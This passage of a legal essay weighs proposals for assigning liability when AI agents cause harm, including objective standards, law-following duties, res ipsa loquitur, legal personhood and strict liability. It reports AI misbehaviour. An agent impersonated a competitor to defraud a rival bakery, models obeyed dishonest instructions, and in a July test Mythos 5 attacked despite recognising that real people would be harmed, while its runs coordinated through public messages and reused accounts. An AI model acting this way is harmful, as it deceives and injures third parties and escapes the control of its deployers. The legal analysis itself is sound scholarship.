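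Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that courts should not look for a state of mind in software. Courts should either presume that an AI system intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions or judge its conduct by an objective standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that build and use the system would then be responsible for it, much as principals are for human agents. Ayres and Balkin reason that nobody should owe less care because they replaced an employee with a program.

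This would help the rival bakery considerably. A human buyer who impersonated a competitor would be committing fraud, and his employer would probably have to pay for it. English law doesn't extend an employer's liability for employees to software, so the rival could get nothing if an AI agent did the same. Under an objective standard, the court would ask whether the agent's act was acceptable, even if nobody had predicted it.

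The proposal is less useful when the agent's task has no human equivalent. A court can easily say how an honest buyer behaves, but would find it harder to say how carefully a reasonable person would trade 10,000 shares in a second. It would still have to decide whether the developer or the bakery is liable.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions, particularly agents that work for governments. The law would treat agents as having duties, but not as having rights or being legal persons. An agent that met this standard would not have sent the email, even if the bakery had ordered it to. The standard would also address the concern raised by the cheating experiments, in which language models carried out dishonest instructions that many people refused.

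In the July test, Mythos 5 could usually recognise, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. Designing an agent to obey the law may therefore take more than teaching it the law, since that knowledge might have no more effect in the middle of a task. A regulator would have to test what agents do during long tasks as well as how they answer questions about the law. If an agent breaks its duty, the duty alone does not compensate the rival for the $40,000, so legislators would also have to make some person answerable for the breach.

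Courts sometimes infer carelessness from an accident itself. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who could not say what had gone wrong inside. The court held that barrels do not usually fall from windows unless somebody has been careless, and left the warehouse owner to explain the accident. The rival bakery could similarly argue that a properly built and supervised purchasing agent does not impersonate people.

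The traditional rule applies when the defendant alone controlled the thing that caused the accident, but control of an AI agent is usually divided. In the July test, Anthropic had shaped the model, while the institute controlled its internet access. A California court dealt with divided control in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an operation with an injured shoulder, and the court let him rely on the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had charge of him while he was unconscious. This gave each of them a reason to explain what had happened. The same approach would suit AI cases well, because developers and deployers hold the logs and test results.

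But the bakery and the developer can rebut the inference by proving that they took every reasonable precaution, in which case the rival loses. The approach helps most when somebody was careless and the victim cannot find out who.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein suggest giving advanced AI systems a limited legal status, with the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that a system with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with people instead of harming them. In the flour case, the rival could sue the agent and collect from its assets, whether or not anyone had foreseen the trick.

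Besides the problem of empty accounts, the July test suggests that an AI agent would be harder to identify as a defendant than a ship, which stays in one piece and can be found in a harbour. The institute carried out 43 separate runs of Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. A court would have to decide whether the defendant was a single run, the whole group or the model they shared. If it was the run, the defendant ceased to exist when its budget ran out. If it was the model, a judgment against one customer's agent might take money that another customer's agent had earned.

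| Approach | Who pays the rival bakery if no person was careless? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Nobody |
| Objective standard for the agent's conduct | The bakery or the developer |
| Duty to follow the law | Nobody, unless the law makes someone answer for a breach |
| Accident as evidence of carelessness | Nobody, once the defendants prove they took care |
| Limited legal status | The agent, up to the value of its assets |
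| Strict liability for the maker | The developer, if the law covers financial loss |

### Does strict liability already close the gap?

Strict liability is the simplest reply to all four proposals, because it can already make the developer pay for harm that nobody foresaw. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a year and one in 100,000 causes $50,000 of damage to a stranger, however careful the developer is. Under negligence, the ten strangers harmed each year bear the $500,000 in losses. Under strict liability, the developer pays and can add 50 cents to the price of each task. The people who benefit from the agent then pay for its accidents, and a developer that halves the accidents saves $250,000 a year.

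This reply is largely right for an injury like the one involving the child and the lawnmower. A court doesn't have to decide what the machine intended or whether it resembles an employee, and giving it a legal status would add nothing. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is still useful for claims that depend on someone's conduct, such as fraud, where the victim may have no defective-product claim.

Existing strict liability rules do not apply to most of the incidents of the past two years. The EU's new directive, for example, would not cover the rival bakery's lost sales, Lemkin's business data or the damage to Shambaugh's reputation. Legislators could extend strict liability to more kinds of loss, but they have usually been reluctant to include financial harm because a single error can affect an almost unlimited number of people.

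Strict liability also depends on damage, and the July test caused none that the institute could find. A developer whose agent nearly compromises thousands of computers pays the same as one whose agent behaves perfectly. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts award punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. A lawsuit would still require some harm, so a duty to investigate and report is more useful for near misses.

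Liability could also fall on the wrong party. The institute switched off the filters that Anthropic supplies to ordinary customers and connected the model to the internet. If Anthropic alone had to pay for any resulting harm, deployers would have less reason to monitor the agents they run. A better rule would let a victim recover damages from either the developer or the deployer, who would then divide the cost according to what each controlled.

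Even a generous liability rule doesn't help a victim who cannot find anyone to sue. Shambaugh learned about MJ Rathbun's operator only because that person chose to write to him, anonymously. The software was free, and even if identified, a hobbyist might have no money to pay damages. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves would help, although Amazon made it for commercial reasons. A registration number that led to a responsible, insured operator would let an injured stranger make a claim without proving who had typed which instructions.
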